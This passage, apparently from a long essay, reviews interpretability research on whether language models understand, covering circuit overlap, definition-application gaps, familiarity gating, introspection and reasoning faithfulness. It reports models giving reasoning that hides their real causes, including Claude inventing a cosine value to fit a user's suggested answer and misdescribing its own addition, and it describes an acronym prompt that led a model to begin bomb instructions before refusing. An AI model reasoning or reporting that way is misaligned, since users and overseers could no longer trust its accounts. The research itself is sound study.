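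Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, controlled for vocabulary more directly in five smaller models and found that the circuits depended mainly on the task. For example, a model had to calculate 2 * 1 + 3, calculate "two times one plus three", or spell out 2 * 1 + 3 in words. The two calculations used similar circuits although they shared no symbols. Spelling out the expression used a different circuit, even though the input was the same as in the first calculation.

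Kisako and colleagues also compared finding the first operation in an expression like 6 + 2 * 5 with analyzing the structure of a short sentence. They found little sign that the two tasks share a general mechanism for structure, even though both require working out which parts belong together.

### Why overlap scores can mislead

Two tasks can appear to share most of their circuits or very little, depending on the units compared. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for six tasks. With whole attention heads and MLPs as the units, one method gave IoUs of 0.62 to 1.00 in Gemma 2 models. The circuits for Boolean logic and for completing a sentence with the right person's name were identical. With single neurons as the units, the overlap was at most 0.12 in all the models tested. These results can both be correct because an MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, and two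 tasks can use different ones. Hanna and colleagues likewise found that every MLP was part of every circuit.

Chance variation in the prompts also lowers the overlap scores. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studied models that rate other models' answers. In Gemma 3 12B, the circuits for any two rating tasks shared about half or more of their components. But the most important connections varied even between halves of the data for the same task. For example, if two halves of one task have an IoU of only 0.6, an IoU of 0.5 between two tasks is a sign of considerable sharing.

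A shared answer format can raise overlap scores. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, three tasks with multiple-choice answers had especially high overlap, but their circuits might share little more than a mechanism for choosing a letter. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) acknowledges the same problem in its comparison of two tasks with yes-or-no answers.

The threshold also matters. A circuit that preserves 85% of performance leaves out many connections with small effects, many of which a stricter requirement would include. Hanna and colleagues warn that a different threshold could change their results. Han and colleagues' result is more convincing because they found the same pattern with thresholds from 0.05% to 5% of neurons.

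A more basic difficulty is that several circuits may explain the same behavior. Suppose a model has two routes to the right answer, either of which is enough. A search for the smallest sufficient circuit may keep only one. If it keeps different routes for two tasks, the IoU is zero, although the model uses both routes for both tasks. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) describes a related case in which two tasks share a set of attention heads. In the largest models, these heads were sufficient for the behavior but not uniquely necessary.

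### Reusing mechanisms across tasks and languages

Some tasks clearly share mechanisms. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In the first, which is the task where Wang and colleagues found backup heads, the model has to complete a sentence with "Mary" instead of "John". In the second, it reads a list of colored objects and has to give the color of one of them. The two circuits shared about 78% of their attention heads, and the heads carried out largely the same process in both tasks.

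This makes sense because both tasks involve choosing one item from several in the prompt and copying it. Hanna and colleagues also found above-average overlap among these two tasks and a third, tracking objects in boxes, with a mean IoU of 0.27. This lower figure is compatible with the 78% because it comes from larger models and counts connections instead of heads, and the same heads can be connected in different ways.

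A language model can use the same features for a concept in different languages, rather than learning a separate set for each. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in different languages. Each time, the same features for smallness and oppositeness became active and activated a feature for largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. Anthropic also reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice as large a proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model does.

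In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages and found a similar arrangement. The models used very similar features across languages, then language-specific steps to produce the words.

How many features a model shares across languages depends on what it is doing. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) looked at slang in English, Hebrew and Russian. Among the 100 features most closely associated with slang in each language, only 9 or 10 were common to all three. That is more than chance would produce, but about 210 features appeared on only one of the three lists. Slang may have less in common across languages than the concept of size does.

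*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that a grammatical mechanism from one language transfers better to languages with a similar structure. Some transfer remains even when the two languages have different scripts, so it can't all come from shared words or word fragments. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) found a similar pattern for features that detect toxic language. Related European languages shared more of these features than distant languages did, and the sharing was greatest in the middle layers.

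The amount of sharing also differs between model families. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that a Gemma model shared about 90% of its features across languages, while in Qwen models the shared proportion rose from layer to layer. Larger models do not always share more. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026), the circuits that match verbs to their subjects became more similar with size in some families, but in others their similarity leveled off or changed only slightly.

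### Defining a concept and applying it

If a model recalls facts and reasons with partly different mechanisms, it might be able to define a concept but not use it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tests for this gap, which it names after Potemkin villages, facades that supposedly hid the absence of real villages. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in that scheme, and then recognized that its words didn't rhyme.

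Mancoridis and colleagues begin with why exams work for people. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will give the wrong definition and write haikus with the wrong syllable count. Because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, a few questions can reveal whether they understand. The researchers call such a set of questions a keystone. Let f be the way someone sorts all possible examples and statements about a concept into right and wrong, and let f* be the correct way. A set S is a keystone if any human f that agrees with f* on S also agrees with it everywhere. A model has potemkin understanding if its f agrees with f* on S but not everywhere.

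The researchers treated a correct definition as the keystone. They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and the models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The models then had to classify examples, generate new ones and edit existing ones. The potemkin rate is the error rate on these tasks when the definition was correct, but Mancoridis and colleagues doubled it for classification so that guessing would score 1:

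| Task | Average potemkin rate | Answers that were wrong | Range of potemkin rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | About 28% | 0.47–0.66 |
| Generate | 0.40 | 40% | 0.23–0.62 |
| Edit | 0.40 | 40% | 0.29–0.52 |

One objection is that a definition isn't enough to show understanding even in people. A teacher might want to see a student use the quadratic formula a few times before concluding that she understands it. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore also required models to classify several examples correctly, but models that met this requirement did only modestly better on further examples.

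The tasks might also be too hard for people. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make. Each example is persuasive, but testing people on the same questions would be a better answer. Some of the psychology questions asked whether posts from an online forum showed a particular bias, and people who understand the bias could easily disagree about that.

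The formal definition is also very strict, since a single wrong answer makes f different from f*. A poet who miscounts the syllables in one line still understands what a haiku is. The models' error rates were too high for occasional slips alone to explain, but some individual errors could be slips of this kind.

In a further test, each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, classified it. GPT-4o's two answers conflicted about 32% of the time, compared with only about 1.5% for the reasoning model o3-mini. A consistent misunderstanding would lead to the same wrong answer in both conversations, so it can't explain all of GPT-4o's errors.

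In another procedure, models wrote new questions, answered them and graded the answers. About 33% of o3-mini's grades were wrong by the researchers' standard. Mancoridis and colleagues treat every such disagreement as a failure to understand the concept, but a model could also miscalculate, or accidentally write a correct answer when asked for a slightly wrong one. The big difference between o3-mini's two results suggests that the procedures measure different things.

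All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rates don't show how often current models fail in this way. Training for reasoning didn't help on every task. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself less often than DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built on, but made more mistakes when editing examples (52% compared with 36%).

Separate mechanisms would explain why a model can define a concept but fail to apply it. Many texts define a haiku in similar words, so a model can recall the definition, but to write one it has to count syllables, which its tokens don't show. A single unreliable representation of the concept could produce the same errors. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could disable the components that matter most for defining a haiku and see whether the model gets worse at writing them. If it did, the two abilities would share at least part of a mechanism, and the failures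 would have to come from some later step.

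## Whether anything coordinates the mechanisms

Beckmann and Queloz write that a model's mechanisms sometimes activate or inhibit one another but "seem to lack centralized or hierarchical control". They compare the model's output to the verdict of a gigantic committee whose members mostly work alone. They argue that people can override a shortcut when it doesn't fit the case, and that people look for explanations that cover more facts with fewer principles.

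Whether anything coordinates the mechanisms depends partly on what counts as coordination. The simplest kind is addition, in which each mechanism adds to the scores of possible next tokens and the model picks the token with the highest total. In gating, one mechanism strengthens or weakens the effect of another. A model that writes out its reasoning can also correct itself over many tokens.

### What addition can't do

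The outputs of different mechanisms can be added together without a coordinator, as when separate routes in Claude 3.5 Haiku jointly produce the answer to 36 + 59. But the combined result exists only in the model's output scores, so no other mechanism can use it until the model has written the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues found a case where it matters whether a model's mechanisms are coordinated. They asked the model to put together the first letters of the words in "Babies Outlive Mustard Block" and immediately explain how to make one. The model refuses when asked directly how to make a bomb, but here it wrote "BOMB", began to explain, and refused only after finishing a sentence.

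According to the attribution graph, separate routes each raised the scores of particular letters. No feature represented the whole word before the model wrote it, so the mechanisms that detect dangerous requests had nothing to detect. Even after the word appeared, the model apparently failed to connect it with the request for instructions. When the researchers then activated a feature for making a bomb, the model could refuse immediately.

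### Gating by familiarity

Claude's handling of unfamiliar names is an example of gating. When Lindsey and colleagues asked it which sport Michael Batkin plays, one route promoted the names of sports, but a stronger one made the model apologize and decline to answer. The second route depends on "can't answer" features, which seem to be active by default when a user asks a question. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

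The familiarity signal doesn't suggest any answer of its own. In an invented example, let its strength be k and let the score for declining be

$$\max(0,\ 5 - k)$$

| Case | k | Score for declining | Score for best answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar name | 0 | 5 | 3 | The model declines |
| Familiar name, fact known | 5 | 0 | 8 | Correct answer |
| Familiar name, fact unknown | 3 | 2 | 3 | Invented answer |

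The last row is a misfire, because the signal responds to the name although the model lacks the fact. Something like this happened when the researchers asked Claude for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper that he didn't write. Some of the familiarity features were weakly active, and suppressing them strengthened the "can't answer" features. For a less well-known researcher, Claude said it couldn't name a paper.

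Interventions support most of this explanation. Activating the familiarity features made the model assign Batkin a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. But activating the features for unfamiliar names wasn't enough to make it decline the question about Jordan, and many of the interventions had to be very strong. The known circuit is therefore probably only part of the mechanism.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had found similar signals in the open models Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They sorted basketball players, films, cities and songs by whether a model could recall facts about them, then used sparse autoencoders to find some directions that were active almost only for known names and others that were active almost only for unknown ones. One direction responded to the real film *12 Angry Men*, and another to the nonexistent *20 Angry Men*.

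Amplifying the "unknown" direction made the smallest Gemma model decline to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. Removing that direction from the model's weights made it decline much less often. The researchers had found these directions in the base model, before the training that teaches a chatbot to admit ignorance. That training seems to have put an existing signal to a new use.

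The same signal influences both whether the model answers and whether it retrieves a fact, for people, films, songs and cities. The attention heads that retrieve facts about a name attend to it less when it is unfamiliar. When Ferrando and colleagues amplified the "unknown" direction for a familiar name, these heads attended less to that name too.

That is more organized than a set of mechanisms that each work alone. Beckmann and Queloz call these features "scattered and isolated checks". "Isolated" seems a little too strong given how much this signal affects, but the check is still specialized. It tracks whether a name is familiar, which is only a rough guide to whether the model knows the particular fact.

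### Corrections that come too late

A check also has to be strong enough to change the result. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models on questions that they could or couldn't answer from the available information. They measured each model's preference just before it wrote its first token:

$$\Delta = \max_{c}\, \text{logit}(c) - \max_{a}\, \text{logit}(a)$$

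Here c ranges over tokens that could begin an answer, and a ranges over tokens that begin an admission of ignorance, such as "I don't know". The sign of Δ matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. Δ was lower on average for unanswerable questions, so the models had some information about which questions they couldn't answer. But they favored answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

Since Δ is mostly a sum of contributions from attention heads and MLPs, the researchers could identify which of these components mattered. In every model it was a small group, typically about 5% of them. Components that promoted answering tended to act in earlier layers than those that promoted declining, which often failed to reverse the preference for answering that had already built up. This pattern differs from Claude's default of declining, perhaps because many of these questions are unanswerable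 for reasons other than an unfamiliar name.

Strengthening the late components by up to three times reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but increased refusals of answerable questions from 32.0% to 41.5%.

Nguyen and colleagues trained a small separate network to read the contributions of these components individually and decide whether the model should answer. It was right 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own preference, and it cut mistaken refusals to 12.7%. So the components contained useful information that the model lost by adding them up. The separate network does roughly what a central controller would do for this one decision, and the models evidently had no equally good controller of their own.

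### A shared workspace

Mechanisms could also coordinate by sharing information. This is the main idea of global workspace theory, which psychologists and neuroscientists use to explain conscious access in people. In this theory, many specialized processes compete to put information into a workspace with limited capacity. Information that gets in is sent to all the other processes, including those for memory, language and action. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) illustrates this with a video in which a person in a gorilla suit walks among players while viewers count one team's passes. Information about the gorilla may never enter a viewer's workspace.

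Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports something similar in Claude. The model's middle layers contain a small, changing set of representations of words it is ready to say but hasn't said. Claude can report them, hold on to them when told to, and use them in many different later computations. In their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who study the human workspace, see "several points of close similarity."

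Some processing bypasses this workspace. *J-Space* describes a case in which a model seems to use a fact involving Spanish by two routes. One route supports automatic language processing, while the other lets the model report the fact explicitly and reason with it flexibly. An intervention disrupted only the second route.

Finding a shared channel doesn't show what the mechanisms do with its contents. In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026), He and Wu give the example of a network with two parts. One part has information about who holds each object, and the other about where each person is. Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. The researchers replace the first part's message with one from a different story, in which Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. The network's answer to "Where is the football?" then reveals how the second part uses the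 message:

- "Room" means that it ignores the message.
- "Kitchen" means that it passes on an answer the first part had already worked out.
- "Hospital" means that it combines the message about Bill with its own information about where he is.

In four small language models built around a workspace, the transplanted message produced the third kind of answer in 97% of cases. Two other models differed only in their training data, but one passed on finished answers while the other combined information. Accuracy scores and ablation did not distinguish the two. The test is harder to apply to a large model because information can also travel by other paths.

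A workspace like Claude's would be good evidence against the idea that the mechanisms work mostly alone. It would be weaker evidence of central control, because a workspace could broadcast a result without judging whether it is right.

### What Claude says about its own addition

To override a shortcut deliberately, a system seems to need some information about which method it is using. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 and then asked how it had found the answer. Claude described the schoolbook method of adding the ones to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. The attribution graph for its answer instead showed one route for estimating the sum's rough size and another for finding its last digit.

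The researchers think this happens because the model learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, but learned to add through whatever adjustments to its weights improved its predictions. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model produces its explanation in a separate computation, after it has given the answer. That computation may never use the representations that led to the answer.

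*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) objects that this sets the wrong standard, since people don't report their neural activity when they explain themselves either. That's a fair reply to anyone who expects a list of activations. But Claude made a claim about the steps it took, and that claim was wrong, whereas a child who says she carried the 1 has usually done so.

People can also be wrong about their own reasoning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites classic experiments by Nisbett and Wilson in which participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that demonstrably weren't the causes. So the addition example doesn't sharply distinguish models from people, but it does show that a system can use a correct method without describing it correctly.

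### Experiments on introspection

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether models can ever report their internal states accurately. He subtracted a model's activations on an ordinary prompt from its activations on a prompt in capital letters, which gave him a vector for "all caps". He then added this vector to the model's activations in an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought.

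Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting. It did so before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept. With the best choice of injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. Lindsey stresses that failures "remain the norm" and that other details in the models' descriptions may be made up.

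In another experiment, he put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's reply. Claude later called the word an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the reply, Claude accepted the word as intended. This suggests Claude used its earlier internal state to judge whether it had meant to write the word.

Models also had some control over their internal states. When Lindsey told them to think about aquariums while writing an unrelated sentence, the concept became more active inside them. When he told them not to think about aquariums, its activity still rose above normal, but by less. This held for every model he tested.

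Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that results like these can have simpler explanations. In one type of experiment, models predicted labels based on their own internal states, but classifiers given only the input text did equally well. In another, models couldn't reliably tell interference with their internal states from manipulation of the input, so they may have detected that something was unusual without identifying its source.

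That objection explains a model's ability to say "yes" better than its ability to name the concept. But a model could also name the concept without introspection, because an injected concept makes related words more likely. To reduce this problem, Lindsey asked whether the model noticed anything unexpected, but he acknowledges that he has no direct evidence that the model internally represents its own state.

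Later experiments have strengthened the case somewhat. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested six open models with measures meant to avoid such confounds. Models with 1 billion parameters did no better than chance, but the ability appeared reliably at 2–3 billion and generally increased with size. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) changed models' internal states without changing the visible text, so the models couldn't have inferred the change from it. The study found that, before they answer, models process information about their internal state and regulate whether to express it.

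Even reliable introspection wouldn't amount to central control. A model that can make the concept of an aquarium more active may still be unable to notice that a rule of thumb is about to give the wrong answer and turn the rule off. Lindsey also found that different introspective tasks were most sensitive to different layers, so the tasks probably don't all depend on one monitoring mechanism.

### Correction over many tokens

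Within a single pass, a late layer can't send its result back to an earlier one. If a late component detects that a question is unanswerable, the early layers have already run. But once the model writes a token, that token enters the first layer in the next pass, so every mechanism in the model has access to a result that only the last layers had before.

This is how Claude eventually stopped in the "BOMB" example. Its own words, "To make a bomb", activated features for harmful requests, which combined with features for the start of a new sentence to make it write "However" and refuse. The correction depended on a rather superficial cue, the start of a new sentence, since the model tended to continue longer when the prompt told it not to use punctuation.

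Developers now train models to write long chains of reasoning before they answer. If such a model first gets 98 for 36 + 59, it can check the answer by subtracting 59, which gives 39 instead of 36, and then try adding the tens and ones separately. The model doesn't have to identify which internal route caused the mistake. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* notes that these models have the same architecture as ordinary language models, so the ability comes from training and not from an added control unit.

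Writing can also change a problem so that a shortcut no longer applies. A model that tends to reject valid arguments with implausible content could replace "apples" and "institutions" with letters before judging the argument's form, which would leave the content-based mechanisms little to respond to. According to *Brittlebench* (2026), psychologists have found that explaining something helps people discover general principles instead of relying on brittle heuristics. Written reasoning might help models in the same way.

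Some evidence suggests that models adapt their reasoning to the problem. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that models propose hypotheses more often as mathematical problems become harder. But they are bad at deciding when to stop. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that harder questions need more reasoning, but that shorter attempts at the same question tend to be better. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes models that reason at length about simple problems and too little about complex ones. Some discard a correct answer they have been given and start reasoning again.

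### When the written reasoning isn't the real reason

All this assumes that the written steps affect the answer. But *Performative Thinking?* (2025) calls the correlation between reasoning length and problem complexity "brittle" in its subtitle. A long chain of reasoning therefore isn't good evidence that the model needed all those steps.

The content of reasoning traces can also mislead. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment by Turpin and colleagues in which the first option was correct in every example. Models then favored the first option in new questions but generally gave other reasons for their choice. When other researchers planted hints about the answer, models used the hints but mentioned them in only a minority of their reasoning traces.

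Lindsey and colleagues traced a similar case inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model had to multiply 5 by the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, and the prompt included a person's suggested answer of 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the attribution graph showed that it had worked backward by dividing 4 by 5. Changing the suggestion changed the supposed calculation. But when the problem needed a square root that the model could calculate, it got the right result whatever the person suggested.

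These experiments show that written reasoning can be a bad explanation of how a model reached its answer, but it may still help control what the model does next. The model multiplied the invented cosine by 5, so the made-up value affected the next step. A chain of reasoning can leave out an important cause and still contain steps that change the answer. An experimenter could test whether a particular step matters by altering it and checking whether the answer changes.

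The cosine example is more worrying because the written steps supported the shortcut instead of overriding it. A model checks its work with the same kinds of mechanisms that produced its first attempt, so the check can have the same bias. Checks are much more reliable when they use something the first attempt didn't, such as subtraction to check addition or a program that tests the result.

Beckmann and Queloz's claim is therefore most plausible for a single pass. Models have gates and probably a shared workspace, but these experiments don't show a general controller that compares mechanisms and chooses the best one. The claim is too strong for a whole reasoning process, in which a model can reject its first method and use another, though not reliably.

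The claim about simplicity is harder to test. A model can check that an answer is right without checking whether it got there by one principle or twenty special cases. To show that a reasoning model seeks simpler explanations, researchers would need to give it problems where both approaches pass the check and see which one it keeps.

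## Whether a system of mixed mechanisms understands

A student who understands multiplication may still answer 7 × 8 from memory, and she may get 17 × 8 wrong because she is in a hurry. Understanding a subject doesn't guarantee that understanding produces each answer, or that each answer is right. Since language models combine mechanisms of very different quality, it helps to separate three questions about them:

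- Did understanding produce this answer?
- Does the system understand this subject?
- Does the system understand in general?

A question about one answer concerns causes, namely which mechanisms raised the score of the token the model wrote. A question about a subject covers a whole range of possible inputs, including ones nobody has tried. The question of whether a system understands in general is incomplete. Chen and colleagues treat understanding as a relation between a system and a target, and "in general" doesn't name a target. It could mean that the system understands most of the subjects people ask it about, or that it can come to understand new ones. A system might have either ability without the other. For example, a model with encyclopedic knowledge might be unable to learn a new game.

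### Removing the general mechanism

One way to find out what produced an answer is to ask what the model would have done without its best mechanism. Take an invented model that classifies years as leap years or ordinary years. One mechanism applies the full rule of the modern calendar: a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, but a year ending in 00 must be divisible by 400. The other mechanism is a shortcut that treats every year ending in 00 as a leap year, perhaps because the training texts mention 2000 much more often than 1900. Positive scores favor "leap year", negative scores favor "ordinary year", and the model adds them up:

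| Year | General rule | Shortcut | Total | Without the general rule | Without the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | +3 | 0 | +3 (right) | 0 (no preference) | +3 (right) |
| 2000 | +3 | +4 | +7 (right) | +4 (right) | +3 (right) |
| 1900 | −3 | +4 | +1 (wrong) | +4 (wrong) | −3 (right) |

For 2024, the general rule alone produces the answer. If a mechanism like this counts as understanding, then understanding produced the answer.

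For 2000, the shortcut would have given the same answer as the general rule, so removing either one alone changes nothing. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and a standard example is two assassins who shoot the same victim at the same moment. Together the two mechanisms supply the whole score, so they can't both be ruled out as causes just because the answer would have been the same without one of them. It is more sensible to say that the general rule contributed to the answer but that the answer didn't depend on it. Someone who sees only this answer learns very little about whether the model understands leap years.

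For 1900, the shortcut overrides the general rule, and the model answers incorrectly. Understanding didn't produce this answer, although a mechanism of the right kind was active. An experimenter who removed only the general rule would see the same wrong answer and might conclude that the model had no such rule, but removing the shortcut reveals it.

It is harder to decide whether this model understands leap years. From 1601 to 2000 it gets only 1700, 1800 and 1900 wrong. A much simpler program that counted every fourth year as a leap year would make the same three mistakes, but only the model contains the full rule.

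Chen and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical case, in which research shows that a person's brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation, but she often misapplies it. We might be reluctant to say that she understands the law. The leap-year model rarely makes mistakes, but it fails whenever the exception for centuries should change the answer, so in practice it does not grasp the exception. It is still closer to understanding than the simple program. If a little more training reduced the shortcut's score from 4 to 2, the model would classify every year correctly, while the simple program would have to learn the exception from scratch.

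In a real model, researchers would also have to check that backup components hadn't taken over after the removal, and the mechanisms would rarely separate so neatly.

Another kind of removal tests whether a body of answers depends on a few principles. Wilkenfeld, in *Understanding as Compression*, describes a fellow graduate student who memorized a long logic proof so he could write it out quickly in an exam. If he had forgotten one step, even a trivial one, he would have been lost. An experienced logician can reconstruct a missing step from the structure of the proof and the rules of the system. For Wilkenfeld, understanding is having a compact core of this kind and being able to generate the rest from it.

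The logician would also soon get stuck if she forgot how to do proofs by induction. So a system that understands should lose little when it loses a single stored case, because it can regenerate the case, but lose a great deal when it loses a principle. A table can't regenerate a lost entry, but its other entries remain. Resistance to damage therefore isn't by itself a sign of understanding. A large collection of unrelated rules may keep working after losing any one of them because each rule does very little.

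### Economy as a ground for trust

Beckmann and Queloz think that a mixture of mechanisms is compatible with understanding but removes a reason for trust that usually comes with understanding in people. People who understand a subject well try to explain many facts with few principles, which Einstein described as the great aim of science. According to Beckmann and Queloz, such explanations support robust predictions and ultimately justify trusting the person who gives them. In a language model, an economical mechanism may be present but have little influence on the answer, as in the syllogisms where plausibility overrides logical form.

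In a related paper, *Why We Care about Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann argue that people have a concept of understanding partly because they need to know whom to trust and learn from. Robust competence is hard to observe directly, so people use understanding as a proxy for it.

An example shows why economy should matter. Suppose a subject has 1,000 kinds of question, and a system correctly answers one question of each of 20 kinds. If one principle produces all the answers, those 20 successes are evidence about the other 980 kinds. If the system has a separate heuristic for each kind, they are evidence only about those 20 kinds. Freeborn draws a similar distinction, using terms from the philosopher Ioannis Votsis. In a unified theory, evidence for one part supports the other parts. A "monstrous" theory just joins independent claims, so evidence for one does not support the rest.

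This argument is good, but it has limits. If testers draw questions at random from those that users will ask and get 1,000 right answers in a row, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.3%, whatever mechanism produced the answers. Economy becomes important when the questions change, because the old sample no longer represents them. This is a serious limit on testing, since people often consult experts because their situation is unusual.

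A simple rule also isn't necessarily trustworthy. A classifier that identifies cows by the grass behind them uses a very simple rule, but it fails when a cow is standing somewhere else. Wilkenfeld therefore requires the representation to be accurate as well as compact.

Mixing mechanisms can even make a system more reliable. If three mechanisms are each right 90% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right 97.2% of the time. But mechanisms that learned from the same texts may well have learned the same misleading cues. If all three always fail on the same questions, the vote is no better than any one of them. So a mixture weakens the case for trusting a model on unfamiliar questions, but how much depends on how often the mechanisms fail on the same ones.

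### Reliability on easy questions

Models can be much less consistent than their ordinary test scores suggest. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that require the same skill but might change the names, the order of the clauses or the layout of the picture.

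The researchers ran each question six times. From the results, they estimated how often a model would get everything right if it tried all four questions in a family four times each:

| Measure | Five best models |
|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 96–98% |
| Right at least once in 16 tries | 100% |
| Right on all 16 tries | 80.5–92.4% (average 85.8%) |

A small error rate can matter a lot when a task requires repeated success. If a model had a 97% chance of being right on each try and its errors were independent, it would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because the errors cluster on particular questions. Averaged over all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong in all six runs, and half from questions it got wrong in only some runs.

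Failing one question only weakly predicted failing its variants. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, had a 93.8% chance of getting one question right four times in a row. If its failures on the four questions in a family were unrelated, it would do this for all four questions 77.4% of the time, and the actual figure was 80.5%. Kelly and colleagues conclude that when the best models fail these tasks, it is rarely because they lack the underlying ability.

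That conclusion is about behavior, and several mechanisms could produce the same pattern. A model with a general method of counting will still give a wrong answer if it overlooks a mug half hidden behind another, and a model that counts by rough visual heuristics could make the same mistake. Another AI model classified about 73% of the wrong answers as involving errors in perceiving an image, so many failures may have happened before any reasoning about the question began.

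Other failures probably have different causes. In 42 of 132 slips on simple text procedures, mostly by smaller models, the response reached the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer. In about 8% of all wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of noticing the change in the question. This looks like the leap-year model's mistake about 1900. But a model with no better mechanism would give the same answer, so only an intervention could show that a shortcut had overridden a better mechanism.

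The researchers kept only questions that had caused at least one failure in a panel of mostly earlier models, so these scores don't estimate how often models make mistakes in everyday use. The scores also don't show that people are more consistent. People working without tools got 90.8% of the original questions right, even after the researchers had removed questions that fewer than three out of four people could solve. Nobody tested people on the variants or asked them the same question repeatedly.

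### Fractured understanding

Freeborn begins with two questions that people ask about this uneven performance. How could a system do so well without understanding, and how could it fail so badly if it did understand? He answers that deep learning systems often have real but fractured understanding, made up of locally reliable pieces that are largely unconnected.

He describes five ways in which this happens:

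- The system's internal variables don't match the natural variables of the subject.
- It uses many local rules instead of a few principles.
- A small change in the input can move it from one local rule to another and cause a very different answer.
- It relies on cues that are useful only in the training data.
- It mixes the relevant factors together, which makes them hard to separate and reuse.

Many networks consist of local pieces, in that if a network's only nonlinear step is the ReLU threshold, its output is made up of flat pieces joined at the edges. Suppose a small network learns how far an object falls in a vacuum from the distances at 0, 1, 2 and 3 seconds, and joins these points with straight lines. Its error between these points is at most about 1.2 meters, the same as when LOOK-UP averages neighboring entries. If the last line continues to 6 seconds, the network gives 117.6 meters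 instead of the correct 176.4. The network has captured a real feature of falling, that objects cover more distance in each successive second, but it can't extend this beyond the range it learned.

Freeborn gives three reasons why patchworks are common. Large networks have room for them. Training improves a network in small steps, so it often finds a set of local rules before it finds a general one. And once the local rules work well enough, there is little pressure to replace them. The network that added modulo 113 found a general procedure because of weight decay and because modular addition has a simple rule. Most training lacks one or both of these conditions.

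Some philosophers think a lack of unity is a more serious defect. Freeborn cites an argument by Prasetya that neural networks resist genuine explanation because each trained network needs its own enormously complex derivation. Erasmus and Brunet reply that an explanation need not unify as much as Newton's mechanics does. The same is true of understanding. Someone who has never noticed the analogy between electrical circuits and plumbing can still understand something about each, though she would understand both better if she saw it.

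Freeborn holds that extending his conclusion to language models would take further work, since he treats their understanding of language and their understanding of the world as separate questions. He mentions their arithmetic heuristics as a possible example of partial understanding. But a model that fails to count the mugs in a photograph may still understand the word "mug", so a single failure can't show which kind of understanding is fractured.

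The hypothesis also needs to predict where the breaks are. Otherwise, any mixed record of success and failure would confirm it. Kelly and colleagues found a family of spatial questions in which 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 failures in 108 runs. Models failed the other three questions only 11 times in total. A break between two local rules could cause this, but so could some detail that makes one picture harder to read. To support Freeborn's explanation, researchers would have to find different mechanisms on the two sides of the break.

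### Performance and heuristics

On an ability-based account, how a system gets its answers is only indirect evidence of whether it understands. If it answers a wide enough range of questions reliably enough, it understands the subject, whether it uses one principle or a thousand heuristics. People usually judge each other this way. An employer judges whether an accountant understands tax law by looking at her work, without examining her brain. On this view, the leap-year model and the program that counts every fourth year understand leap years equally well, because they always give the same answers.

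The difficulty is deciding which performances count. Chen and colleagues point out that a system's performance can hide a competence that would appear under other conditions, and can also overstate what the system is able to do. If answers given after a little more training count, the two leap-year systems are no longer equal, and no test of their present answers would reveal the difference.

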